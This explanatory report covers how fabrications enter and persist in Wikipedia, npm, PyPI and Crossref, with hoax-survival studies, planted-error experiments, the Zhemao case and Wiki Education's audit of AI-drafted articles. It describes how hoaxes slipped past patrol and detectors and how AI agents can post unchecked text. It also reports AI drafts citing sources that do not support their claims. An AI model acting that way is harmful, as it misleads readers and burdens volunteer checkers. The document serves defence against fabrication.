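# Fabrications written by AI in wikis, registries and other community-maintained records: how they enter and why they persist

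## How entries get into records that anyone can edit

A community-maintained record is a shared set of entries that outside contributors add to and largely check themselves, such as a wiki, a software registry or a bibliographic database. The best known is Wikipedia, where volunteers maintain an English edition that had about 7.27 million articles in December 2026. Programmers rely on public registries of free code, and researchers rely on databases that record which papers cite which.

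A fabrication is an invented claim, source, name or thing presented as real, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. People were putting fabrications into these records long before language models existed, but doing so now takes less effort because a model can write a passable encyclopaedia article, with footnotes, in under a minute. Most of the measured evidence concerns AI-drafted text, which a language model wrote and a person posted. There is much less evidence on AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one.

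### Wikis

A wiki is a website whose readers can change its pages. On most Wikipedia pages, every reader sees an edit as soon as it is saved. The software keeps all the earlier versions in a page history, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Anyone who objects to a change can restore the previous version, which editors call reverting. A public list shows the latest edits across the site, and an editor can add a page to a personal watchlist to get an alert when it changes.

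This design makes damage easy to undo but does little to prevent it, so it works only where edits are checked. Software does some of the checking. ClueBot NG, a program that estimates whether an edit is vandalism, often reverts bad edits within minutes or seconds. But a calm, grammatical sentence with a footnote has very few signs of vandalism that such a program can detect.

New Wikipedia articles get an extra check. Under the guidelines of the new pages patrol, experienced volunteers examine every new article unless its creator has a permission that exempts trusted writers. The patroller looks at any software warnings, checks the page history, reads the article, and reviews at least a sample of the accessible sources. Then the patroller passes the page, nominates it for deletion, or leaves the decision to a colleague. Attack pages, copyright violations and vandalism take priority, and an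 administrator can delete a blatant hoax without discussion. In May 2024, 809 users had the reviewer permission, and administrators brought the number of possible patrollers to 1,668. Search engines are not supposed to list a page until it has passed, but according to the guidelines, the oldest pages in the queue may already appear in search results.

A patroller can follow the guidelines and still pass an article after opening only two of its nine sources. Patrol covers only new pages, so the only check on a sentence added to a ten-year-old article is whoever happens to be watching that article.

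Wikipedia also has long-standing rules for bots, programs that edit without a person deciding on each change. Under its bot policy as of May 2024, an operator had to describe each task and have it approved by a group of technically skilled volunteers, usually after a short supervised trial. The bot needed its own account, whose name had to show that it was automated. The operator was responsible for everything the bot did and had to repair any damage. Bots could normally make no more than twenty edits a minute. Anyone planning to create many pages (editors had suggested "anything more than 25 or 50" as the threshold) needed approval for that too.

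The same policy barred unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections, so a program that composes whole paragraphs goes well beyond what it allowed. But the approval process screens only operators who apply. Administrators may block an unapproved bot on sight, though they first have to recognise it, and an agent that writes fluent prose from an ordinary-looking account is harder to recognise than a script that fixes commas. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors added a rule on the text itself, which bans most AI-written article content.

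### Software registries

A package registry is a public store of reusable code. A programmer types a package's name into an installation tool, and the tool downloads whatever code the registry holds under that name. The largest registries include npm, for JavaScript, and the Python Package Index (PyPI).

Publishing a package on npm is easy by design. According to npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages*, a publisher opens an account, makes a folder, runs a command that generates a description file, writes a readme and some code, and runs one more command to publish. The publisher must have two-factor authentication switched on or an access token that bypasses it. A project can also choose to hold a package in a staging area until one of its own maintainers approves it. This protects the project against a stolen password, but it doesn't help a stranger judge whether the project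 is what its publisher says it is.

Package names go to whoever registers them first. *Package Index Name Retention* (Langa, 2017) set out the rules for PyPI, where all packages share one flat set of names and any user may upload. If someone registers the name of a well-known project hosted elsewhere and uses it for an obscure package, the project's developer has no claim to the name, however famous the project becomes. PyPI's maintainers do remove empty packages that only occupy a name, and they reserve some names in advance for security reasons. npm also prohibits squatting, which it defines as publishing a package with "no genuine function", but according to npm's *Dispute Resolution* its staff do not look for offenders. Anyone can therefore usually register a package name that a chatbot has made up.

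The existing checks are aimed at malicious code. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects that year, roughly 360 a day, and more than 2,000 malware reports. Staff dealt with 66% of those reports within four hours and 92% within a day. These times are measured from when somebody files a report, so they leave out how long the package was available beforehand. PyPI's software also flags new names that look like attempts to imitate existing ones.

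npm went further in July 2026 and put a check in front of publication. As described in GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), software now scans each new package before anyone can install it, which typically takes about five minutes, and the package then goes live, waits for manual review or is blocked. Ordinary Wikipedia edits face no such delay. Still, the scan is for malware. A harmless package whose readme boasts of features it lacks contains nothing for a malware scanner to find.

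### Bibliographic databases

Entries reach a citation database less directly, because hardly anyone types them in one at a time. An author writes a paper's reference list. The publisher sends it, with the paper's other details, to a body such as Crossref, the membership organisation through which many academic publishers register DOIs (permanent identifiers for published works). Databases can then link the citing paper to the cited one and count the citations.

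When a reference arrives without a DOI, as many do, Crossref searches its records for a work that matches the details supplied and adds the DOI if it finds one. Crossref (2026) attributed just over half of its citation links to this automated matching and the rest to publishers.

A reference to a paper that nobody wrote should match nothing, but a failed match does not trigger a warning. Crossref's *Retrieving identifiers for deposited references* explains that the system stores unmatched references and periodically tries them again. This is sensible because many real works, especially old books, have no DOI, and others get one late. But it also means that a failed match doesn't show whether a paper is invented or simply has no DOI. Confirming that a cited paper exists falls mostly on authors, reviewers and publishers before the reference list is sent to Crossref.

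### Three kinds of author

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation, which is often but not always true. Likely continuations are mostly true on subjects that thousands of documents cover, but they can be false on a minor village or a forgotten engineer, and the prose sounds just as assured. Citations are especially prone to error because their form is so regular. The surname, year, title, journal, volume and page numbers can each be plausible even when no such work exists. Letting the model search the web helps with this, though it can still attach a claim to a real page that does not contain it. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, acknowledged in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that newer models invent less, but still called the problem "very, very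 bad".

A developer turns a model into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. A person supplies a goal, and the model outputs an instruction, such as to open a page or save an edit. The surrounding software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which then outputs the next instruction. An agent with a wiki account can pick a thin article, add three paragraphs and reply to an editor who complains before its operator has read any of the text.

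The same false sentence can come from quite different sources. A hoaxer knows that it is false. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016), a study of more than 20,000 Wikipedia hoaxes, uses "hoax" to mean a falsehood deliberately fabricated to pass as truth. A person who posts AI-drafted text may believe it or may never have looked closely, and is often trying to help. When an AI agent acts alone, the sentence may go live before any human has seen it.

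Volunteers have to remove a fabricated sentence whatever the intent behind it, so intent matters less to them than how many fabrications there are and whether there is anyone to ask. A hoaxer without AI has to make up each detail by hand. Someone pasting from a chatbot can produce far more, but can also answer a question such as "did you read this book?", and the answer may settle the matter. An AI agent will answer too, but its reply is weak evidence because it comes from the same process that produced the sentence. It is more useful to ask the agent's operator, if the account gives any clue to who that is.

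### Two ways for a footnote to be false

For example, an invented sentence about an invented town might read, "The Harrow Lane footbridge in Eastmere, opened in 1911, was the first in the county built of reinforced concrete." Its footnote might read, "D. Whitcombe, 'Early Concrete Footbridges', *Journal of County Engineering* 14 (1987), p. 203."

If Whitcombe never wrote such an article, the footnote is a non-existent reference, a citation to a work that was never published. A suspicious reader can check the contents of volume 14 of the journal and see that the article is missing, perhaps in ten minutes. The thing described, here the bridge, can also be invented.

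Suppose instead that the article is real and page 203 does discuss the Harrow Lane footbridge, but gives no opening date and never calls it the first of anything. Wikipedia's editors call this failed verification, meaning that the source exists but does not contain the claim. The citation passes every quick check, because the title is in the catalogue, the link works and the topic fits. Only someone who gets the article and reads the page will notice the problem, and a volunteer with forty other pages to check may not do that. The bridge may even have opened in 1911, in which case the sentence is partly right by luck.

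Wikipedia deals with both through its verifiability policy. Under the policy as it stood in April 2024, readers must be able to check an article's content against reliable published sources, and editors may not add a fact, even one they are certain of, until such a source has published it. A source supports a claim only if it states the information explicitly. The policy doesn't test whether a claim is true, so the bridge sentence fails even if every word is correct, and a mistake in a respected newspaper can pass.

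An older version of the policy put this bluntly as "verifiability, not truth", which some readers took to mean that Wikipedia did not care about truth. Editors have disputed that reading in a Wikipedia essay, *Verifiable but not false*. Another essay, *Verifiability, and truth*, describes verifiability as a minimum that an entry must meet and says that errors have got in because a reliable source printed them first. The rule still makes good sense for volunteers, because a stranger who knows nothing about concrete can compare a sentence with a page much more easily than they can find out what happened in Eastmere in 1911.

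The policy's weak point is how it divides the work between people who add claims and people who challenge them. Whoever adds a claim has to supply the source, and anyone may remove a challenged claim that has none. But once an editor has offered a source in good faith, anyone who wants the claim removed must point to a specific problem with it. Editors also may not reject a source because it is expensive or hard to reach. Both rules protect honest contributors who use printed books, but they also give a sentence with a fabricated footnote more protection than a sentence with no footnote. A footnote takes almost no effort to produce with a language model, while checking the one on the Harrow Lane bridge could take a trip to a library.

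### Entry, survival and reuse

A fabrication in any of these records goes through up to three stages. The first is entry, which covers who or what added the fabrication and which checks, if any, it passed, such as a patroller checking a sample of the sources or a malware scan.

A fabrication's survival time is how long it lasts before someone flags it. Researchers start the clock at different moments, so their figures are hard to compare. The Wikipedia hoax study, for instance, counts from patrol and leaves out any time before that. A fabrication that survives a long time may have fooled many careful readers, or nobody may have opened the page, and those two situations call for different remedies.

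An entry is reused when somebody or something outside the record relies on it, such as when a journalist repeats it, a programmer installs the package, or a later paper copies the reference. AI companies' products do this constantly, since they draw on Wikipedia to answer users' questions, as AFP noted. Reverting the page does not correct any of those copies. An editor may later find the claim repeated elsewhere and cite the repetition as its source, which is known as a citation loop or citogenesis. Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids citing Wikipedia itself, sites that mirror it, or publications that rely on it, but an editor can apply the last part of that rule only if the publication discloses where it got the claim.

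## Wikipedia's human hoaxes and how long they lasted

The best measurements of how long fabrications last come from hoaxes that people wrote without AI, nearly all of them before language models were in common use. These measurements show how well Wikipedia's volunteers caught invented articles when someone had to make up every detail by hand, but they can't show how AI fabrications behave.

Kumar and colleagues tried to collect every hoax article that editors had caught on English Wikipedia. They counted an article if a user had created it, a volunteer had patrolled it, an editor had flagged it as a hoax, and an administrator had deleted it after a discussion. They found 21,218 such articles. Survival time here is the time from patrol to flagging. The stages before and after were usually short, since volunteers patrolled 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day, and the discussion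 after flagging took less than a day for 88% of the hoaxes.

### The survival curve

Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, in practice during the patrol itself. The share rose to 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. About 1% of the hoaxes lasted more than a year.

A hoax that survived its first day had a 90% chance of lasting at least another day, a 50% chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year, and its odds kept improving with age. One likely reason is that editors catch the clumsy hoaxes first, so those that remain are better made or harder to find. Another is that nobody has the job of questioning an article once it has passed patrol.

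In Kumar and colleagues' count, patrollers flagged 12,901 hoaxes and passed 2,692, or about one in six. Other editors caught many of the missed hoaxes within a day.

A small change in the share of hoaxes flagged on the first day has a large effect on how many survive. Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that people post 1,000 hoaxes that behave like those in the study. Editors flag 920 on the first day, so 80 survive it, and 40 survive the first month. If there were 10,000 hoaxes instead, and editors flagged only 80% on the first day because the hoaxes were more polished or the patrollers were busier, 2,000 would survive the first day. If half of those again lasted the month, 1,000 would remain.

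| Hoaxes posted | Caught on first day | Survive first day | Survive first month | Last a year beyond the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | 80 | 40 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 800 | 400 | 144 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 360 |

The number of month-old hoaxes rises 25-fold, from 40 to 1,000. A factor of 10 comes from the extra volume, and the other factor of 2.5 comes from the share that editors miss on the first day, which rises from 8% to 20%.

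The weakest assumption is that a hoax's odds of surviving after it gets past patrollers stay the same. If overworked patrollers let clumsy hoaxes through, ordinary readers might spot them fairly soon, and fewer than half would last the month. If the hoaxes got through because they were better made, more than half might last that long.

### Readers and links

Most hoaxes had few readers. Among the 1,175 that lasted at least a week, the median was 3 page views a day, compared with 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days. But 1% drew 100 or more views a day, and 24 had more than 10,000 views each before anyone flagged them.

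Thousands of people can evidently read an invented article without any of them flagging it. Kumar and colleagues found that hoaxes that lasted longer had more views in total, and that heavy daily traffic went with only slightly earlier detection (a correlation of −0.23). These results contradicted the idea they were testing, that each reader has some small chance of exposing a hoax. If that were true, popular hoaxes would come down quickly and obscure ones slowly, and both would end up with about the same total number of views.

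The researchers also used five months of Wikipedia's server logs to see which web pages had sent readers to hoaxes. The 213 hoaxes with usable traffic had an average of 1.1 incoming links. Most had none, and 7% had five or more. These numbers only weakly support the abstract's description of the long-lived hoaxes as "well cited across the Web". However, the method could only find links that somebody had clicked, so it missed books and articles that repeated a hoax without linking to it, which can start a citation loop.

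Readers' attention may also influence where hoaxes appear. In *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023) studied 83 known hoaxes, using traffic to the genuine articles each one linked to as a rough measure of interest in its topic. For each hoax, and for all the genuine articles created the same day, they calculated (b − a) / (b + a), where b is the median traffic in the week before the article was created and a is the median in the week after. The hoax scored higher than the genuine articles' average in 75 of the 83 cases, by a mean of 0.123. If the genuine articles had scored zero, that would mean about 28% more traffic before the hoax was created than after.

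This fits the idea that hoaxers pick subjects people are already reading about, though it doesn't show that the attention caused the hoaxes. The sample is small and comes from a public list of hoaxes that lasted more than a month or made the news. The published 95% confidence interval, 0.1227 to 0.1234, is far too narrow for 83 scores that fall on both sides of zero, so the count of 75 out of 83 is the safer figure.

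### What the survivors had in common

To find out what helped a hoax last, Kumar and colleagues selected 301 "successful" hoaxes, which had stayed up for at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. They compared these with hoaxes that were caught at patrol, genuine articles, and genuine articles that an editor had wrongly flagged. In the table below, the share of plain text is the share of a page's source made up of ordinary words rather than markup, such as links, footnotes, images and summary boxes.

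| Type of article | Median length in words | Average share of plain text | Median links to other articles | Creator had registered within the past hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 71 | 58% | 12 | 3% |
| Successful hoax | 134 | 71% | 11 | 25% |
| Failed hoax | 105 | 92% | 0 | 60% |
| Genuine but wrongly flagged | 81 | 81% | 3 | 25% |

Successful hoaxes looked much more like Wikipedia articles than failed ones did. Editors seem to have relied heavily on appearance, since the articles they wrongly flagged were genuine but poorly formatted, and often written by newcomers. The finding on length is less certain, because Elebiary and Ciampaglia found in their smaller sample that most hoaxes were about as long as genuine articles or slightly shorter, with a few very long exceptions.

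Other differences are harder for a reader to see. The pages a genuine article links to tend to link to one another because they belong to the same subject, and hoaxers had trouble imitating this. Genuine subjects were also more likely to appear in other Wikipedia articles before getting their own, which happened with 60% of the genuine articles and 40% of the successful hoaxes.

The earlier mentions of hoaxes often looked planted. In 24% of cases the first mention was less than an hour old when the hoax appeared, compared with under 5% for genuine articles. Users who had not logged in wrote 45% of these first mentions, against 19% for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspected that many of these users were the hoaxers, but could not confirm it.

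### People against a classifier

The researchers then trained a program to tell hoaxes from genuine articles. It used ten features, such as length, links, earlier mentions and the creator's editing history, whereas AI-text detectors judge the prose. On a test set with equal numbers of successful hoaxes and genuine articles, it classified about 91% correctly. The most useful signals were the creator's history and whether the pages an article linked to also linked to one another.

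Far fewer than half of Wikipedia's articles are hoaxes, which limits what such a classifier could do alone. Suppose one article in a thousand were a hoax, and the classifier correctly identified 91% of hoaxes and 91% of genuine articles. Out of 100,000 articles, it would flag 91 of the 100 hoaxes along with nearly 9,000 genuine articles. It could still give volunteers a shortlist. When the researchers ran it over Wikipedia's history, it flagged a biography of "Steve Moertel", supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had been on the site for 6 years and 11 months. An editor confirmed that it was a hoax and deleted it.

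The classifier was much worse at predicting which hoaxes would get past patrol, with 66% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. Much of the outcome may depend on luck, such as which volunteer happened to open the page, and on qualities of the writing that the ten features didn't capture.

To test how well ordinary readers could spot hoaxes, the researchers paired 64 successful hoaxes with 64 genuine articles in 320 combinations. Ten paid online workers judged which article in each pair was the hoax, using only the text in front of them. They were right 66% of the time, while the classifier was right on 86% of the same pairs.

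The classifier had information that the readers lacked, so the comparison is not quite fair to them. When the researchers restricted it to features visible on the page, its accuracy fell to 47%, slightly worse than chance. The readers did better than that because they could understand what the articles said. Almost all of them identified "Mama Mo Yeah" as a hoax, but only a third identified a fake Malaysian television channel. They also doubted some real subjects, including a Philippine radio station with a short, awkwardly written article.

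The researchers had chosen genuine articles that matched the hoaxes in length, links and markup, so formatting couldn't help readers tell them apart. Readers were misled because they still treated short, sparsely linked pages as suspicious and long, well-linked ones as real. The third of the hoaxes that fooled people most were about 2.7 times as long as the third that fooled them least. This habit is sensible on Wikipedia at large, where most failed hoaxes are nearly bare text. It stops working when someone formats a hoax properly, and a language model can produce the links and summary boxes as easily as the prose.

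### Hoaxes that nobody had found

The percentages in the survival curve are shares of the hoaxes that editors eventually caught. The study leaves out any hoax that was still up and unflagged when the researchers collected their data, so the true curve must have a longer tail.

One such hoax came to light in February 2026, when an editor nominated a biography of the American composer Jacob Isaacson for deletion because it had no reliable sources. The article had been up since June 2008. The editor noticed that its creator had edited only one other article, about the band Pram, and emailed the band. A member replied within the hour that he had invented Isaacson for a film festival performance. The page had drawn less than one human view a day, and no other article linked to it. Tens of thousands of Wikipedia articles more than ten years old still have no sources. Most are probably about real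 things, but nobody knows how many are hoaxes.

Other researchers also can't easily check the results. Administrators had removed most of the hoaxes from public view, and the team saw them under a non-disclosure agreement, according to Stanford SNAP's data page, *Wikipedia hoaxes*. The team could publish only 64 of them.

The study also covers only whole articles. Wikipedia has no label for a single false fact in an otherwise correct article, so Kumar and colleagues could not collect such facts.

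### Single false sentences

A researcher can avoid both problems by planting the false sentences, because the researcher then knows how many there are, including any that nobody finds. An early test of this kind suggested that Wikipedia was very good at catching them. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) recounted how the professor Alexander Halavais added errors, such as a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours.

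That result may be weaker evidence than it seems, because an editor who finds one bad edit will often check the same user's other changes, so a single discovery can clear out the whole set. The philosopher P. D. Magnus (2008), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, tried to reduce this problem by making his "fibs" harder to connect to one another. He added them to articles about philosophers in November and December 2007 and watched each for 48 hours.

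Magnus's raw data, published in full in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, list 36 false claims. Editors removed 15 within 48 hours, marked 3 more as doubtful or needing a citation, and left the other 18 untouched. *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) reports a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes, and about twice that on less prominent articles.

Even so, editors traced some of the fibs to the same source. One editor removed false claims about Hempel, Montaigne and Aquinas within about a minute of each other, and another did the same with Santayana, Malcolm and Green. Anderson estimated that 20–25% of the fibs were caught this way. Someone who added only one false sentence would presumably have been less likely to be caught.

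The timing resembles the survival curve for whole articles. Of the 18 responses, 16 came within nine hours and only two in the remaining 39 hours. But a far smaller share of the fibs drew any response. Editors caught six of the 36 in the first hour, whereas they flagged 90% of the hoax articles within an hour of patrol. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 90% leaves out hoaxes that nobody found. Still, a gap this large is what one would expect if patrol catches most hoax articles, while false edits to existing articles are caught only by whoever is watching those articles.

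It is hard to tell from the list why some fibs survived. Editors removed a claim that a drunken Hegel had run naked through his house chanting the Lord's Prayer, but left both a bland claim about Kant's poetry and an outlandish one that McTaggart had owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose. The fibs have no footnotes in Magnus's list, and an editor who removed one warned him about adding content without a reliable source. A fib with a plausible footnote might well have survived longer.

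Magnus repeated the experiment fifteen years later and, in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023), reported "surprisingly similar results", although Wikipedia and its community had changed a good deal. He called the original methods crude, and a moderate improvement could easily go unnoticed in samples this small. In a blog post about the repeat, *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus compared the old panic about Wikipedia with the new one about generative AI. He thought the first had mostly faded without being resolved, and that people might get used to AI's falsehoods in the same way. But he also cited Jim Hendler, who had made the same comparison in an earlier talk at Magnus's university and pointed out that Wikipedia's community did change its practices to address some of the worries.

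A two-day test is too short to show how long a false sentence can last. Gregory Kohs ran a longer one, inserting misinformation into thirty articles over several months. According to his summary, quoted in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015), 63% of the insertions lasted for weeks or months. *An article is a construct* (2013), an opinion piece in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, lists a hoax that lasted six years, a claim that the town of Brierfield in Lancashire was the main inspiration for Tolkien's Mordor.

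For most of 15 years, the English Wikipedia article on the Warsaw concentration camp, a real place, stated that the camp had gas chambers and that 200,000 people died there. According to the European Jewish Congress' *Wikipedia page on Warsaw death camp was 15-year old hoax*, both claims are unfounded, and the article and others that repeated them had more than 500,000 views in English.

Honest mistakes can last as long as hoaxes. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes research in which the median time to correct a citation to a retracted paper was nearly four years, though it was 228 days for papers in the physical sciences. An editor could have found the problem by looking up the paper.

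A fabrication can also do damage quickly. The Signpost's list includes a claim from September 2010 that a federal judge in Florida displayed mounted bear heads in his courtroom. The claim lasted about a day, long enough for the radio host Rush Limbaugh to repeat it on his show.

### Three hoaxes that lasted for years

Jar'Edo Wens was supposedly an Australian Aboriginal god of "earthly knowledge and physical might". The name is probably "Jared Owens" with different spacing. An unregistered user, active for eleven minutes in May 2005, created the two-sentence article and added a god called "Yohrmum" to a list of deities. Editors removed Yohrmum much sooner than Jar'Edo Wens, which stayed until March 2015. By then, volunteers had translated the article into French, Polish, Russian and Turkish. The Journal reported that a book on atheism had also included the god in a chapter on gods that had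 "fallen out of favour".

The hoax was short, poorly formatted and unsourced. In August 2009 an editor put a warning on the page that it had no sources, but nobody asked whether the god existed for another five years. Volunteers had so many unsourced pages to deal with that the warning didn't make this one stand out.

A Wikipedia article dating from July 2007 described in 4,500 words the Bicholim conflict, an invented, undeclared war between colonial Portugal and the Maratha Empire in India. Reviewers awarded it "good article" status, a mark of quality that few Wikipedia articles have, and it kept that status for about five years until an editor exposed the hoax in 2012. The Signpost explained that reviewers often knew little about the subjects they assessed and rarely checked the sources. In a comment below the piece, another editor argued that the hoax should have been easy to spot, because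 none of the article's main references could be verified online and nothing elsewhere supported the story.

Both articles were older than patrol, which began in November 2007, so neither fits the definition that Kumar and colleagues used.

The Signpost's writer called Wikipedia "extremely vulnerable" to falsification, but argued that elaborate hoaxes were still few because inventing convincing references took intellectual effort. That effort put up "a high wall" in front of the bored schoolchildren and trolls who made up most of Wikipedia's vandals. The argument was reasonable in 2013 but is much weaker now that a chatbot can write the references.

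In the third case, an editor called Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles about medieval Russia on Chinese Wikipedia between 2012 and 2022. Many of them centred on an invented silver mine at Kashin, a real town. Zhemao could not read Russian, so she used translation software on Russian sources and made up whatever it left unclear. She then wrote further articles to support the earlier ones. Some of her footnotes cited editions that nobody had published, and one on medieval mining cited an article about modern automated mines.

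The classifier's most effective signals would probably not have caught Zhemao. Her account was years old, and her articles linked to one another and mentioned one another's made-up details. She claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to fake support for her work. A veteran editor gave her an award in early 2022.

A few months later, a novelist named Yifan read about the silver mine while researching a book. He liked the detail about its soil and refining methods, but noticed that the matching Russian articles were much shorter or missing. He asked Russian speakers to check the references and published what they found in June 2022. Zhemao apologised that month and said she was a housewife with no advanced degree. Volunteers reviewed her edits to more than 300 articles and asked people who knew the history to help tell the real princes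 from the invented ones. They were still working on it a month later.

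## AI-drafted articles from organised editing programmes

Unlike Zhemao, people who paste a chatbot's text into Wikipedia often don't know that they are adding fabrications. Some of the clearest evidence about them comes from programmes that recruit, train or pay editors, because the organisers know who their contributors are and can review everything they wrote. All of this evidence concerns AI-drafted text, not AI agents.

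### Wiki Education's audit

Wiki Education is a non-profit that helps university instructors set Wikipedia editing as coursework. Its programmes bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that its staff had spot-checked newcomers' citations since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, mainly to check that the sources existed. In the first half of 2025, they noticed more and more articles with chatbot-style formatting, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places.

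Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, then ran every article that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 articles, or 5.8%. No flagged article dated from before ChatGPT's release, and the share flagged rose from term to term afterwards. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month that summer reviewing the flagged articles.

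They expected to find invented references, but only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had any. More than two-thirds failed verification because they cited real, relevant sources that did not support the text. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Spot checks in earlier years had looked for invented references, and a reviewer who checked only that the sources existed would have passed 93% of the flagged articles.

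Newer models don't seem to have fixed this. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a September 2026 panel at which Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest suitable sources. He said that linking a specific claim to a specific source is "where AI usually completely breaks ...".

Some of the unsupported claims may be true, such as the opening date in the Harrow Lane example. The audit measured how much of the text was unsupported, and nobody knows how much of it was false.

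The audit also lacks a comparison, because Wiki Education gave no failure rate for the 2,900 articles that Pangram did not flag. Students misread sources and misplace footnotes without AI too. Nearly every cited sentence in a typical student's article probably wouldn't fail, but the audit can't show how much worse the AI-drafted articles were. The 2,900 probably also include some AI-drafted articles that Pangram missed.

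Cleaning up the articles took far more time than the students had probably spent on them. Staff moved recent work back to sandboxes, which are practice pages outside the encyclopaedia. They cut other articles down to a few supportable sentences and proposed deleting those they thought could not be saved. Proposed deletion is a light procedure for uncontroversial cases, and any editor who disagrees can cancel it. Other editors cancelled several of these proposals, even though staff had found the articles' content wholly fabricated. Wiki Education attributed this to Wikipedians' differing opinions about AI. These editors may also have seen fluent prose with real sources and not repeated the checks, since most of the text that staff removed looked acceptable on a quick reading.

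### How a detector works

An AI-text detector scores how closely a passage resembles a language model's writing. One approach uses the tendency of models to produce likely next words. Binoculars, an open-source detector, measures how predictable a passage is to one language model, adjusts for how predictable that sort of text would be anyway, and treats unusually predictable prose as a sign of AI.

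Pangram is a language model trained to tell human writing from AI writing. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram divides a document into segments, gives each segment a probability, and produces an overall score and a label. Users of a detector must choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human text.

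Neither kind of detector checks sources or facts. A chatbot's draft may get the same score whether an editor has checked every line or none, and a hoax written by a person, such as Jar'Edo Wens, should pass as human writing. Wiki Education's detector was useful because it flagged 178 articles for staff to read, and staff then found the false footnotes by reading the sources.

Pangram works best on plain paragraphs. Wiki Education found that it wrongly flagged some students' bibliographies, which mix prose with standard citation formats, and some outlines made up of headings and fragments. Staff turned off the alerts for those exercises and changed their software to remove wiki markup before sending text to Pangram. In other cases, Pangram correctly flagged AI-written text, but the students had copied it from an existing article to improve it, so the flag was not evidence that they had used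 AI themselves.

Light use of AI is a harder problem. Many students whose text Pangram flagged said they had only used Grammarly, a writing assistant, to correct their prose. In Wiki Education's experience, Grammarly's smallest corrections never triggered Pangram, but its more advanced writing features did. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on text that AI had only refined. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged 80% of it and GPTZero, a rival detector, flagged 49%. A flag therefore can't show whether a model added new claims to an article or only reworded a person's own sentences.

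Machine translation can also make AI detectors less accurate. In an earlier test recounted in *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), 14 detectors were 96% accurate on human writing but only 76% accurate on human writing that software had translated into English.

Articles with several authors can also mislead a detector. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a trial on a published article that openly quoted long passages from ChatGPT. Pangram rated the whole document 93% human, and some of the ChatGPT passages were in segments it labelled human with high confidence. In another trial, sentences changed category when only the text around them changed. These trials are too small to give an error rate, but Wikipedia articles are often mixed in this way, unlike the texts used in most laboratory tests. *WETBench* (2025) notes that researchers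 have generally tested detectors on text that a model wrote from a bare topic and a simple prompt, whereas editors also use models for narrower tasks.

The two kinds of error need separate figures. In the newspaper study, Pangram wrongly flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT, or 0.1%. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere ran Pangram on edits that Wiki Education students made between 2015 and ChatGPT's release, without giving it the dates, and it rated all of them human. These are strong results, but they don't show how Pangram rates text that people write today with a grammar assistant switched on.

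The academic integrity study found that, at the same threshold, Pangram missed 13.5% of the texts labelled as AI-written and GPTZero missed 38%. This may help explain why the two detectors disagreed on 118 of the 1,000 articles compared in the newspaper study. In 108 of those cases, Pangram flagged an article that GPTZero did not.

### What volunteers look for by eye

Most Wikipedia editors have no AI-text detector connected to their watchlists. The main volunteer effort against AI-drafted text is WikiProject AI Cleanup, founded by a group of editors in 2023. In 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, co-founder Ellia Lebleu said that they had noticed unnatural writing in articles and managed to produce similar prose with ChatGPT. They picked out its catchphrases, which they could then search for on Wikipedia.

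The volunteers have since collected many more, with examples, in Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing. Chatbots tend to exaggerate a subject's importance, for example by writing that a railway station "stands as a testament" to something. They add shallow analysis at the end of sentences, often in a clause that begins with "underscoring". They may also leave in remarks addressed to the user, or format headings in Markdown, a markup language that Wikipedia does not use. None of these signs proves that a chatbot wrote the text, because language models are trained on human writing, including that of Wikipedia's editors.

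Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* advises editors who find a suspicious phrase to look through the page history for the edit that added it. The text turns out "startlingly often" to date from before 2023, in which case a person almost certainly wrote it. The phrases typical of AI also change as models change, and "delve", for instance, points to 2023 or early 2024. The original edit may contain clearer evidence that someone has since removed, and the history sometimes shows several editors correcting the same passage without realising why it had so many mistakes.

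The volunteer then begins the slow work of removing any non-existent reference, along with the content it was supposed to support, and checking that the article accurately summarises the remaining sources. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the project, retells the volunteers' example of a beetle, *Estola albosignata*. AI-written paragraphs in the beetle's article cited real German and French sources, but both were off topic, and the French one was about a different species. A search for catchphrases can lead an editor to such a page, but someone still has to read the sources to find out that they are off topic.

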